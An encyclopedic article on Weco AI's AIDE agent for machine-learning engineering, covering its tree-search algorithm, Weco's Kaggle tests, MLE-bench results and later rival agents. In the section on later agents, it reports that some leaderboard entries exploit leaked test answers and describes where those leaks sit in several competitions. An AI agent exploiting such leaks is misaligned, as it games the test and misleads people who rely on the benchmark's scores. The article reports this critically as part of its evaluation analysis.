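# AIDE, Weco AI's tree-search agent for machine-learning engineering

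## The 2024 release and how AIDE searches for solutions

AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration) is an open-source program that uses a large language model to do machine-learning engineering. It prompts the model for a complete script, runs it, records its score, and then prompts for a repair or an improvement, keeping every attempt in a tree. Weco AI released it in April 2024. It is unrelated to Aide, CodeStory's code editor. AIDE's best-known result came in October 2024 from OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which tested three such programs on 75 past data-science competitions. AIDE won the most medals.

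Machine-learning engineering is the work of getting a predictive model to perform well on a given dataset. An engineer prepares the data, picks a kind of model, trains it, measures its errors and tries again. Much of the work is trial and error because nobody can tell in advance which change will help. In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) give this trial and error as their reason for automating the work.

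Google's Kaggle website turns such work into contests. The organiser publishes training data with the right answers and a test set without them. Competitors train models on the training data and submit predictions for the test set. According to Banachewicz and Massaron in *The Kaggle Book*, Kaggle splits the test set in two. One part determines the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other stays hidden until the close, when it determines the final ranking on the private leaderboard. Competitors who tune their models against the public score start to fit chance features of that part of the data, and their scores on the hidden part reveal this. The top finishers receive bronze, silver or gold medals. To judge their own progress, competitors usually set aside some of the training data and score their models on it. AIDE also uses this score, called the validation score, to guide its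 search.

AIDE is a program that builds a language model's prompts, runs the code the model writes and decides what happens next. Such a program is usually called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness, and it is needed because a language model on its own only produces text. Users can pair AIDE with models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or with one on their own machine, so each of its scores depends on both the scaffold and the model.

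Weco AI was founded in 2023, and co-founders Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu are its chief executive and chief technology officer, according to AI Engineer's *Weco AI*, a profile from a conference organiser. Jiang's doctoral research at University College London was in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from trial and reward, according to AI Engineer's *Zhengyao Jiang*. Weco now sells a broader code-optimisation platform but keeps the original agent available under the permissive MIT licence. The project's repository, Weco AI's *AIDE ML*, describes the agent as a "reference build".

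### The algorithm

Jiang and colleagues treat the engineer's task as an optimisation problem. Let S be the set of possible solutions, here Python scripts, and let h be a function that gives each script a number, such as its accuracy on validation data. The goal is the script with the highest number:

```
s* = argmax h(s),  for s in S
```

When the score measures error, where lower is better, AIDE reverses the comparison. The function h is "stateless", meaning a script's score depends only on the script, not on the steps that led to it. AIDE can therefore compare any two scripts directly, and it can leave one line of work and return to it later without loss.

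Older tools for automated machine learning, or AutoML, search a much smaller S. H2O AutoML, which Weco used as a comparison, tries six kinds of model (one of them a blend of the others), drawing their settings at random from a predefined grid. AIDE's scripts can contain anything a programmer might write, which makes S far too large to search blindly, so AIDE relies on the language model's knowledge of the field to propose scripts worth running.

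The paper gives the whole procedure in nine lines:

```
1  T₀ ← ∅
2  s ← s₀
3  for n = 1, 2, …, N:
4      sₙ ← f(s, Σ(Tₙ₋₁))
5      vₙ ← h(sₙ)
6      Tₙ ← Tₙ₋₁ ∪ {node (sₙ, vₙ), edge (s → sₙ)}
7      s ← π(Tₙ)
8  end for
9  return the script with the highest h among s₀, …, s_N
```

Lines 1 and 2 create an empty solution tree T and an empty script s₀. Line 3 starts a loop of N steps, which is 20 by default in the open-source package. In line 4, the coding operator f calls the language model to write a new script from the current base script s and a summary Σ of the tree so far. Line 5 runs and scores the new script, and line 6 adds it to the tree as a node linked to the script it came from. In line 7, the search policy π picks the script to work on next. After the loop, line 9 returns the script with the best score.

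The coding operator takes three forms, each with its own prompt:

- **Draft** starts from nothing. The prompt casts the model as a Kaggle grandmaster, the site's top rank, and requests a plan of a few sentences followed by a single-file program. The first design should be simple, and it should not repeat a modelling approach already in the summary.
- **Debug** supplies a broken script together with its error output and requests a fix that leaves the general approach alone.
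- **Improve** supplies a working script and requests exactly one change to it.

AIDE chooses which of these comes next using a few fixed rules in ordinary code, without consulting the model. It writes first drafts until the tree holds a preset number of them (five by default). After that, it debugs with a preset probability, choosing at random among the broken scripts it has not yet tried to fix and skipping any branch that has reached the limit on consecutive repairs. Otherwise, it writes another draft if no script works, or improves the working script with the best score so far, an approach called greedy search.

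Each draft starts a separate tree, so *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a study of ways to visualise AIDE's runs, describes the result of a run as a forest. Each run in its experiments had 30 nodes. Jiang and colleagues describe the same structure as a single tree by joining the drafts to the empty script s₀.

The summary Σ gives the model a compact memory of earlier attempts. In the released code, it lists the plan, finding and validation score of each script that worked, but not its code. It omits failed scripts, so a model drafting a new approach isn't warned if a similar one has just crashed. AIDE also includes a short data preview in its prompts, with facts such as the number of rows and the column names. This helps the model choose a sensible validation split or scale its settings without a long description of the dataset.

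Scoring takes a separate model call. After each run, a model receives the task, the script and the printed output, and fills in a form with whether there was a bug, a short summary of the finding, the validation score, and whether a lower score is better. AIDE marks a node as buggy if the script crashed, if the reviewing model reports a bug, or if no score came back. The symbol h therefore stands for a process in which a model-written script sets aside some data, computes its own score and prints it, and a model copies the number from the printout.

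The rule of one change per improvement comes from experimental method. If a new script has a different optimiser, two extra features and a new way of filling in missing values, and the error falls, it is unclear which change was responsible. With one "atomic" change, the difference in error between parent and child reflects that change's effect, apart from random variation between training runs. The summary then lists small experiments whose results can be interpreted. The changes also add up. When Jiang and colleagues measured the scripts that GPT-4 Turbo wrote inside AIDE, a combined index of code complexity dipped at first and then rose fairly steadily over the run.

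AIDE's approach differs from ReAct, a common design for language-model agents from 2023. A ReAct-style agent works in one continuous thread. It adds every action and result to the prompt, and the model uses that whole history to decide what to do next. Jiang and colleagues object that the prompt grows until it fills the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in, and that the design doesn't take advantage of problems where each attempt can be scored separately. AIDE gives its model one script at a time, along with the summary. The summary still grows with every working script, but by a few sentences instead of pages of logs.

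In exchange, AIDE's model has less freedom than a ReAct-style agent, which can open a data file, notice an odd column and investigate it at once. AIDE's model has to write a full script to learn anything beyond the data preview, and its prompts include an instruction not to propose exploratory data analysis.

### A worked example

The AIDE repository includes a sample task, which is to predict the sale price of each house from a table of its features. The score is the root-mean-square error between the logarithms of the predicted and true prices, so lower is better, and an error of 0.13 means that a typical prediction is off by very roughly 14%. The run below and its scores are made up. It assumes three initial drafts and a limit of two repairs in a row. The last column shows the hidden test error, which AIDE is never given.

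| Node | Built on | Operation | Script or change | Validation error (invented) | Test error (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | draft | linear regression on the numeric columns | 0.160 | 0.163 |
| 2 | – | draft | gradient-boosted trees on all columns | crash: text where a number should be | – |
| 3 | – | draft | small neural network | crash: wrong array shape | – |
| 4 | 2 | debug | convert text columns to numbers | 0.136 | 0.139 |
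| 5 | 3 | debug | correct the array shape | runs, but prints no valid number | – |
| 6 | 4 | improve | predict the logarithm of the price | 0.129 | 0.137 |
| 7 | 5 | debug | train in smaller steps | still no valid number | – |
| 8 | 6 | improve | add total floor area as a column | 0.131 | 0.133 |

Node 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its code was faulty, but one repair produced node 4, which immediately became the best script in the tree. The neural network's branch reached the limit after two failed repairs, so AIDE will not return to it, even if a third repair would have worked.

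Node 8 did slightly worse than its parent on the validation data, so node 6 remains the best and the next improvement starts from it again. Suppose that the plain linear regression in node 1 was the better foundation. Converting its text columns would lower its error from 0.160 to 0.141, and then predicting the logarithm of the price would lower it to 0.121, better than anything in the table. Greedy search would not find this solution because it improves only the best node, and node 1 would still be worse than node 6 after the first change. If none of the single changes that the model proposes to node 6 lowers the error, the search has reached a local optimum, a solution better than everything one step away but worse than something further off.

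The rule of one change at a time makes this worse. If two changes help only in combination, the first will usually look like a failure, and the greedy policy will return to the previous best solution before trying the second. Starting with several drafts gives some protection, but only against a bad first idea, since the policy compares the drafts before refining them and then builds on the best one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the simple greedy policy may lead to local optima on harder research tasks, and several later agents replaced it with other search policies.

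The last column of the table shows a separate weakness. AIDE returns node 6, which has the lowest validation error, although node 8 does better on the hidden test. A gap of 0.002 on a few hundred houses is well within chance, and picking the top score from many attempts favours lucky ones. If twenty scripts are equally good and each validation score carries independent, normally distributed noise, the best score will on average overstate its script's quality by about 1.9 standard deviations of that noise. Mistakes in a script can distort the choice more than chance does. A script that leaks information from the validation rows into training will report a very good score, become the leader, and have all further improvements built on top of it. In long runs of AIDE with GPT-4o, Chan and colleagues found that the number of medals sometimes fell as the run went on, which they attributed to AIDE's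 "imperfect method" of selecting its best attempt.

### Weco's own tests

Weco assembled 63 Kaggle competitions, among them image and time-series problems, and picked out 16 lighter ones that use tabular data, the rows and columns of a spreadsheet. For those 16 the team submitted AIDE's predictions to Kaggle by hand in February 2024 and took the real leaderboard ranks. The main measure is the share of human entrants that AIDE beat. In a contest to predict demand for rental bikes, for example, it ranked 262nd of 3,243, ahead of 91.9%. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Jiang and colleagues report these averages:

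| Method | Human entrants beaten, on average | Competitions above the human median |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo | 51.4% | 50% |
| Human using ChatGPT | 41.2% | 18.75% |
| H2O AutoML | 35.3% | 18.75% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 0% |

AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent popular at the time, plans a task and carries out the steps. AIDE's lead over AutoGPT is the more informative comparison because both used the same model. The average covers a wide range, from 13% of entrants beaten in the worst competition to 92% in the best.

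Across Weco's competitions, most tasks cost less than $1.50 in language-model fees at early-2024 prices, and the most expensive cost about $2.50. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that trained the models.

The comparisons are weaker than they look because none of the rivals had much chance to iterate, and AIDE's advantage comes partly from repeated attempts. H2O AutoML got 600 seconds per competition to select a model, and the settings for AutoGPT also list a maximum runtime of 600, while the paper gives no matching limit for AIDE. The human with ChatGPT worked only from the competition's overview and data pages, and submitted the first valid result. That fairly represents someone who wants a quick answer, but it is a poor measure of what an engineer with ChatGPT could do with an afternoon and an incentive to rank higher.

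The "above median" column in the paper's competition-by-competition results also appears to have its labels reversed. The bike-rental result, which beat 91.9% of entrants, is marked "False", and the result that beat only 13% is marked "True". All 16 rows follow this pattern. Because eight results fall on each side of the median, the 50% total is the same either way.

Across all 63 competitions, AIDE beat an average of 48.2% of entrants and passed the median in 31 (49.2%). These figures are estimates because Kaggle seldom releases its test answers. Weco instead held out part of the training data as its own test sets and estimated where AIDE's scores would have fallen on the leaderboard. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets may differ from Kaggle's, and that GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have included discussions of these competitions. They found no significant link between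 AIDE's performance and how recent a competition was, which is some evidence against the second concern.

Weco's 2024 announcement claimed that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors, but how much that means depends on who entered. Eleven of Weco's 16 tabular competitions belong, judging by their names, to Kaggle's Playground series, which Banachewicz and Massaron describe as a place to learn and practise, only a little harder than the contests for beginners. On the 75 competitions of MLE-bench, the best models available at the time of the announcement would have passed the human median only about 10% of the time. Chan and colleagues took this gap as evidence that their own selection was harder, not that Weco had misreported its results, and the make-up of Weco's 16 competitions supports them.

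## The October 2024 MLE-bench results

Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench on October 10, 2024. They built their harder selection from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, dropping the community-run ones, which get less vetting, and screening the remaining 586 by hand. A competition qualified if its description was clear enough to work from, its scoring rule could run on the team's own computers, and its subject was still relevant to modern machine learning. The team also avoided datasets that are popular outside Kaggle, because language models are more likely to have seen them in training. The 75 competitions they kept cover 15 kinds of problem. Entrants predict how mRNA vaccines degrade in one competition and look for ink in scans of ancient scrolls in another.

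The team also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. It rated 22 competitions low in complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). The 22 low-complexity competitions form MLE-bench Lite, a smaller version with 158 GB of data instead of 3.3 TB.

Where Kaggle had not released the test answers, the team split the public training data again, usually keeping 10% of it as a new test set. It then compared each agent's score with the private leaderboard and awarded medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams entered:

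| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 1 for every 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 1 for every 500 entered |

The main result is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze. A perfect score would require a medal in every competition in the benchmark. When Chan and colleagues checked Kaggle's records in October 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in that many different competitions.

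### Test conditions

Each attempt lasted up to 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU, 36 virtual processor cores and 440 GB of memory. Agents could check whether a submission file had the right format, but the checker gave no score. They had to train a model to make the predictions and could not write in answers by hand or look up other people's solutions. Most setups had three seeds, meaning independent attempts at every competition. AIDE had 16 seeds with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and 36 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

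AIDE's two rivals were general-purpose scaffolds. OpenHands and MLAB (short for MLAgentBench, the earlier benchmark it came from) both let the model choose its next action from a set of tools, such as opening a file or running a command. The team modified all three scaffolds to fix obvious failures. For AIDE, it made these changes:

- AIDE treated a script that produced no submission file as buggy, and it took the file into account when choosing its final script.
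- The prompts put more stress on the submission file and told the model how much time and how many steps remained.
- AIDE shortened very long data previews and retried when a model provider limited its requests.
- GPT-4o reviewed the output of every script, whichever model had written the code.

The settings also made AIDE debug whenever it had an eligible broken script, and allowed up to 20 repairs in a row on one branch. A single script could run for up to nine hours.

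It is unclear how many scripts AIDE could write per attempt. Chan and colleagues give a maximum of 500 nodes in their main text and describe the 5,000 nodes in a longer experiment as ten times as many. But their list of settings gives 2,000 steps, and each step adds one node. The discrepancy probably made little difference to the o1-preview result, because most attempts probably ended well short of either limit. Running all 75 competitions once used an average of 127.5 million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 15.0 million output tokens, or 200,000 output tokens per competition. Spread over 500 nodes, that would be 400 tokens each, too few for a typical script.

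### Scores by scaffold and model

The table shows percentages of all attempts, with one standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from random variation) after each medal rate.

| Scaffold | Model | Valid submission | Above human median | Gold medal | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 9.4% | 16.9% ± 1.1 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 5.0% | 8.7% ± 0.5 |
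| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 4.4% | 7.6% ± 1.8 |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% ± 1.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 2.7% | 4.4% ± 1.4 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% ± 0.5 |

Changing the model inside AIDE mattered about as much as changing the scaffold around GPT-4o. Much of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o came from producing valid submissions far more often. The share of valid submissions that won medals rose only from about 16% with GPT-4o to about 20% with o1-preview.

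AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at the low-complexity competitions, 8.8% at the medium ones and 10.0% at the high ones. The complexity labels reflect an engineer's working time, while a medal depends on how well the other entrants did, so the medal rate need not fall at each level. AIDE with o1-preview won no medals in image segmentation, object detection or forecasting. On tabular data, the kind of problem Weco originally built AIDE for, its medal rate was 18.9%, compared with 18.8% for AIDE with GPT-4o. OpenHands with GPT-4o reached 20.0% there, with a standard error of 7.4 points, so AIDE's overall lead must have come from other kinds of problem.

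Chan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between scaffolds to persistence. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they were told to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The team had even reworded the description of MLAB's final-answer tool to discourage this. AIDE's model can't stop early because the program keeps prompting it for another script until the time or node allowance runs out. OpenHands and MLAB also had a wider choice of tools, which gave them more ways to fail. For example, MLAB often filled its context window by opening files thousands of lines long.

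With GPT-4o, AIDE and OpenHands produced valid submissions about equally often, but AIDE's beat the human median twice as often. This is consistent with AIDE continuing to work after OpenHands had stopped at a first answer. Jiang and colleagues also credit AIDE's solution tree and its short, focused prompts. The experiment can't separate the effect of these features from the effect of working longer, because no rival agent had a simple loop that forced it to continue.

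With all three scaffolds, the models often overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended the run, and rarely accounted for how long their code would take. They also didn't always use the format checker, even though their prompts encouraged it.

### Weco's comparisons

On its repository page, Weco AI cites MLE-bench as showing that AIDE's tree search "wins 4 × more medals" than OpenHands. That figure compares AIDE using o1-preview (16.9%) with OpenHands using GPT-4o (4.4%), but Weco AI doesn't mention the difference in models there. When both use GPT-4o, AIDE wins about twice as many medals. Jiang and colleagues give both ratios. They state in their introduction that the twofold lead is for GPT-4o, and later write "nearly four times" for AIDE with o1-preview.

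Even the twofold figure is approximate, because OpenHands had only three seeds. Moving its medal rate up or down by one standard error gives a ratio from 1.5 to 2.9. The benchmark's team ran OpenHands only with GPT-4o, so there is no matching figure for o1-preview.

Jiang and colleagues also compared o1-preview with and without AIDE on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite:

| Measure | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with AIDE |
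|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | 63.6% | 92.4% |
| Above human median | 13.6% | 59.1% |
| Gold medal | 6.1% | 21.2% |
| Any medal | 7.6% | 36.4% |

This comparison keeps the model fixed, so it tests the scaffold better than the fourfold claim does. The result with AIDE also agrees with the 34.3% from the main experiment. The sample is small, though. The percentages are consistent with three attempts at each competition, which would mean 5 medals in 66 attempts without AIDE and 24 in 66 with it.

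The larger problem is that the paper doesn't define "alone". Something had to run the model's code, and the paper doesn't specify whether o1-preview could see error messages, revise its script or use the full 24 hours. If it wrote only one script per competition, the comparison shows the benefit of making many attempts instead of one. Any program that ran the code and prompted the model for another version might then have produced much of the improvement, even without tree search.

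### More attempts, time and hardware

To find out how far extra resources would raise AIDE's score, Chan and colleagues first estimated how often it would win at least one medal in k separate attempts at a competition. The measure is called pass@k. If c out of n recorded attempts at a competition won a medal, then:

```
pass@k = average over competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random include no medal. If 2 of 16 attempts at a competition won medals, a single attempt picked at random has a 12.5% chance of being a medal winner, and a random set of eight has a 77% chance of including at least one.

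With o1-preview, AIDE's medal rate rose from 16.9% for one attempt to 34.1% for eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview in one. In their conference slides, Chan and colleagues justify this measure, pass@k, by pointing out that people with an automatic score can run many attempts and keep the best. However, they would match the pass@k rate only if they always picked a medal-winning attempt when there was one. Without the hidden test scores, they would have to choose by validation score and would sometimes pick the wrong attempt, so 34.1% is an upper limit on what eight attempts would achieve in practice.

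The team also ran AIDE with GPT-4o for 100 hours per competition instead of 24, saving and grading its best script every hour. The medal rate reached 11.8%, compared with 8.7% in the standard runs. AIDE earned many of the medals in the first couple of hours and the rest slowly, and it occasionally lost one by choosing the wrong script as its best.

GPT-4o scored much higher with six separate attempts, totaling up to 144 hours, than with one 100-hour attempt. Part of the difference arises because pass@k counts only the best attempt. The difference also fits with greedy search getting stuck, since each new attempt starts from new drafts.

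Adding GPUs made no clear difference. AIDE with GPT-4o had a medal rate of 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. In the two-GPU logs that the team read, AIDE never tried to use the second GPU. The result without a GPU is more surprising, because many of the competitions involve images. It suggests that GPT-4o's medals came mostly from models small enough to train on a CPU, or that its scripts made poor use of the GPU.

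These experiments were expensive. Running one seed of the standard test can take 1,800 GPU-hours (75 competitions at 24 hours each), plus language-model fees.

### Tests for contamination

As in Weco's own tests, the models may have seen discussions of these public competitions during training. Chan and colleagues had reason to worry about this because, in early experiments, an untuned version of GPT-4 could recite several rows of data from Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition after seeing the first few.

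The team first tested whether AIDE did better on competitions that GPT-4o was more familiar with. To measure familiarity, they calculated the average probability that the model's base version assigned to each token in a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are typically winners' accounts of their methods. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The team found no correlation between these probabilities and AIDE's performance.

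For the second test, the team rewrote all 75 task descriptions to remove Kaggle's name, the competition's title and any unnecessary background. AIDE with GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. However, some identifying details remained. In the rewritten version of a chemistry competition, the task is still to predict the "scalar_coupling_constant" between pairs of atoms, and the description still lists the original data files. A model that knew the contest could easily recognise these details.

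The team also compared every medal-winning submission with the 50 leading public notebooks for its competition and found none similar enough to suggest copying. An automated check for rule-breaking flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning submissions from AIDE with o1-preview for possibly writing in answers by hand, but human reviewers judged all of these false alarms.

Together, these checks make wholesale copying unlikely. They are weaker evidence against the reuse of general strategies, such as knowing which kind of model won a similar contest. They also apply less to the 16.9% headline result, because the familiarity and disguise tests used only GPT-4o. The agents won medals on competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. This pattern is ambiguous because recent competitions are often harder, as the team notes, but their solutions have also had less time to enter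 training data.

### Comparison with human entrants

Kaggle's Grandmaster rank requires five gold medals, and AIDE with o1-preview averaged about seven across the 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues warn against treating these as equivalent, and in their slides they call the comparison "not apples-to-apples". Some of the original contests awarded no medals, the new test sets and grading code differ slightly from Kaggle's, and the agents could use methods that didn't exist when many of the human entrants competed. On the other hand, the human entrants often had weeks or months to work, and many contests let them submit up to five times a day and see a public score each time.

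The mix of medals supports this caution. In a contest with 1,000 teams, Kaggle would award about 12 golds and 50 bronzes. AIDE with o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of attempts and bronze in only 3.4%. An agent slightly better than most human entrants would win mainly bronzes. The surplus of golds suggests that a few contests were unusually easy for AIDE, perhaps because newer pretrained models could beat almost everyone in an old competition, or because test labels had leaked. Such leaks later came to light in several of the 75 contests.

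## Later agents and tests of whether tree search drives the scores, 2025 to 2026

AIDE topped the official MLE-bench leaderboard until May 2025, when two newer agents passed it within days of each other. By mid-April 2026 the top entry had a medal rate of 77.8%, more than four times AIDE's. Chan and colleagues maintain the leaderboard, which lists AIDE with o1-preview at 17.1%, slightly above the 16.9% in their paper. Some of the entries that followed are:

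| Agent | Model | Date | Hours per attempt | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | May 2025 | 24 | 22.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | May 2025 | 24 | 31.6% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | September 2025 | 12 | 35.1% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 12 | 61.3% |
| Disarray | four models from three companies | February 2026 | 24 | 77.8% |

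Disarray's entry is marked "known leakage", a label used since April 2025 for agents whose developers acknowledge that they exploit leaked test answers. Chan and colleagues list four competitions with such leaks. In one about requests for free pizza, a data field reveals whether each request succeeded. In a kidney-imaging competition, the test folder contains the outlines that entrants are supposed to draw. A smartphone-positioning competition includes log files that make a perfect score trivial. The team has postponed repairs until a second version of the benchmark so that existing entries remain comparable.

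Four competitions make up only 5.3% of the 75, so these leaks alone can't explain Disarray's 16-point lead over MLEvolve. But there may be other unreported leaks, and Disarray's code isn't public. The mark depends on disclosure, so an unmarked agent may have benefited from the same files.

The leaderboard can't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better scaffolds, because most entries changed both. Running times also differ, and hardware may too, since Chan and colleagues recommend a standard machine but don't require it. Only R&D-Agent's May 2025 entry used o1-preview, as AIDE did, and it scored 5.3 points higher. R&D-Agent then gained another 12.7 points with GPT-5 in half the running time, but its code may also have changed between the two entries.

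In one later test, a stronger model improved AIDE's results only slightly. *MARS*, a 2026 paper on a rival agent, reran AIDE and reported medal rates of 15.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro. The paper's other results match the leaderboard's figures for the 15 high-complexity competitions, so the AIDE results probably cover the same competitions. If AIDE made three attempts at each, it won seven medals with the older model and eight with the newer one. MLEvolve, also using Gemini 3 Pro, scored 42.2% on those competitions. The gap suggests that the scaffold matters, but 44% of AIDE's attempts with Gemini 3 Pro produced no valid submission, so compatibility problems may explain part of the gap.

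### Meta's study of search policies and operations

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, mostly at Meta, separated AIDE's greedy search policy from its draft, debug and improve operations, then varied each part. They tested the resulting agents on MLE-bench Lite, with 20 seeds for the open model DeepSeek R1 and 10 for OpenAI's o3. Each attempt had 24 hours and one H200 GPU.

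One alternative to greedy search was Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to branches that look worse. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of:

```
U(v) = Q(v) + c × √( ln N(u) / (N(v) + ε) )
```

Q(v) is the average score of node v and its descendants, N(v) is the number of visits to v, and N(u) is the number of visits to its parent. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second term is larger for branches with fewer visits, and c sets its weight. Suppose one child averages 0.80 after nine visits and another averages 0.70 after one, with ten visits to the parent. The search picks the first child if c is 0. Raising c to 0.25 changes their values to about 0.93 and 1.08, so the search picks the second.

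The other alternative, evolutionary search, keeps a fixed-size population of scripts, favors high scorers as parents, and replaces the weakest scripts with the parents' offspring. Meta's full version adds an operation called crossover, which can combine two scripts.

With AIDE's original operations, neither alternative did noticeably better than greedy search. Setting c to 0, 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference. Removing AIDE's summary of earlier attempts also barely changed the medal rate, although Jiang and colleagues had presented the summary as central to the design.

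Toledo and colleagues concluded that the operations were the bottleneck and rewrote them. The new prompts call for simple ideas at first and more complex ones as a node gains children. When the model drafts or improves a solution, its context includes only earlier attempts that started from the same node, which encourages variety. When it debugs, its context includes the full chain of previous repairs, so that it doesn't undo and redo the same fix. The prompts also encourage reasoning models to think longer.

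| Change | Model | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE moved to Meta's computing environment | o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| AIDE's operations replaced, greedy search kept | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Greedy search replaced by Monte Carlo tree search, new operations kept | DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% | 47% |

The largest gain came from changing the environment while keeping AIDE's method the same. The new environment had a much more powerful GPU, a shorter time limit per script and other technical differences, so the cause of the gain is unclear. But the result does show that comparisons between leaderboard entries can be unreliable when the entries ran on different machines.

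The study also found that AIDE's medal rate would have been 16.6 points higher if it could have used the hidden test score to choose scripts throughout its search. Using the test score only to choose the final script would have added 9 to 11.6 points for all the agents. Better selection could therefore raise the medal rate more than any of the changes to the search policy. Over 90 hours, AIDE's medal rate levelled off, while greedy search with the new operations peaked at about 53% and then declined as it overfitted the validation data.

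Toledo and colleagues found that using fewer seeds could change the rankings, and they recommend at least 10 seeds per competition, preferably 20. Most leaderboard entries use about three.

*FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, and a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to work better when useful improvements were common, and broader search when they were rare. A seventh agent, which switched to broader exploration whenever progress stalled, beat all six.

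### One long session against elaborate scaffolds

Toledo and colleagues still had the scaffold run the model's code, but they suggested that future work could use full coding agents as operations. A coding agent can read and write files and run commands itself within one continuous session. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested how much the scaffold still helps once the model can do this.

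Most of their experiments used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench competitions, with the same hardware for every method. Their 95% confidence intervals reflect variation between repeated attempts, but not how the results might change with a different set of competitions.

The first comparison gave the model up to six hours to produce one submission. In the chat version, the model received the task and an overview of the data, wrote a complete script, and saw the error output if the script failed. In the coding-agent version, it could inspect the data and run code itself. Switching from chat to the coding agent had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly, and the much smaller Gemma 4 also improved.

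The researchers then built search trees in which each node was a whole coding-agent session. They compared four policies over 24 hours: always continuing from the latest node, always continuing from the best node, favouring neglected nodes with a formula similar to Meta's, and starting over each time. The policies did not differ significantly. The largest difference in the average share of human entrants beaten was 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Because a session could last six hours, some of these trees may have had only a few nodes, leaving the policy little to choose from. This makes the result weaker evidence about trees of several hundred short scripts.

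A setup called Malena removed the tree altogether. The model worked in one session for the full 24 hours, and the scaffold only prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Malena's medal rate was 59.4%, 6.6 percentage points higher than that of greedy search (confidence interval 0.5 to 12.8).

It also chose its final submission more reliably. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test this directly, that a single session tends to reuse one validation split, which makes its scores comparable, whereas separate sessions each create their own. If this explanation is right, it also applies to AIDE, because its scripts can each set aside different data and the highest score may come from the easiest split.

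Finally, they compared Malena with four published scaffolds on 30 competitions, after fixing three of the leaks and a fault in a fourth competition. MLEvolve is closest to AIDE because it builds a tree of complete scripts from individual model calls. Arbor, AiScientist and ScienceFlow coordinate coding agents in different ways. The table gives medal rates with 95% confidence intervals, and dashes mark combinations the researchers didn't report.

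| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% (55.6–64.4) | 62.5% (58.3–66.7) | 44.4% (37.8–51.1) | 17.8% (14.4–21.1) |
| Arbor | 60.0% (56.7–63.3) | 45.8% (41.7–50.0) | 50.0% (45.6–54.4) | – |
| AiScientist | 52.2% (46.7–57.8) | 47.1% (42.3–52.2) | 45.6% (40.0–51.1) | 20.0% (15.6–24.4) |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% (46.7–54.4) | 39.2% (35.0–42.5) | 26.7% (21.1–32.2) | 22.2% (17.8–26.7) |
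| ScienceFlow | – | 24.4% (18.9–30.0) | 34.4% (28.9–40.0) | – |

With the three stronger models, Malena matched or beat every rival, as Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash was within the margin of error. With Gemma, however, MLEvolve beat 10.5 percentage points more human entrants than Malena did (interval 6.4 to 14.7), although their medal rates did not differ significantly. A weaker model such as Gemma may still need a program to organise its work.

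The scaffold still affected scores. With GLM 5.2, the medal rate ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% depending on the scaffold. Even small changes had an effect. Removing Malena's tools for checking the time and hardware and for managing background jobs lowered its medal rate by 8.9 points, and adding scheduled time reminders lowered it by 10.6. With strong models, the study found no benefit from additional mechanisms for directing the search.

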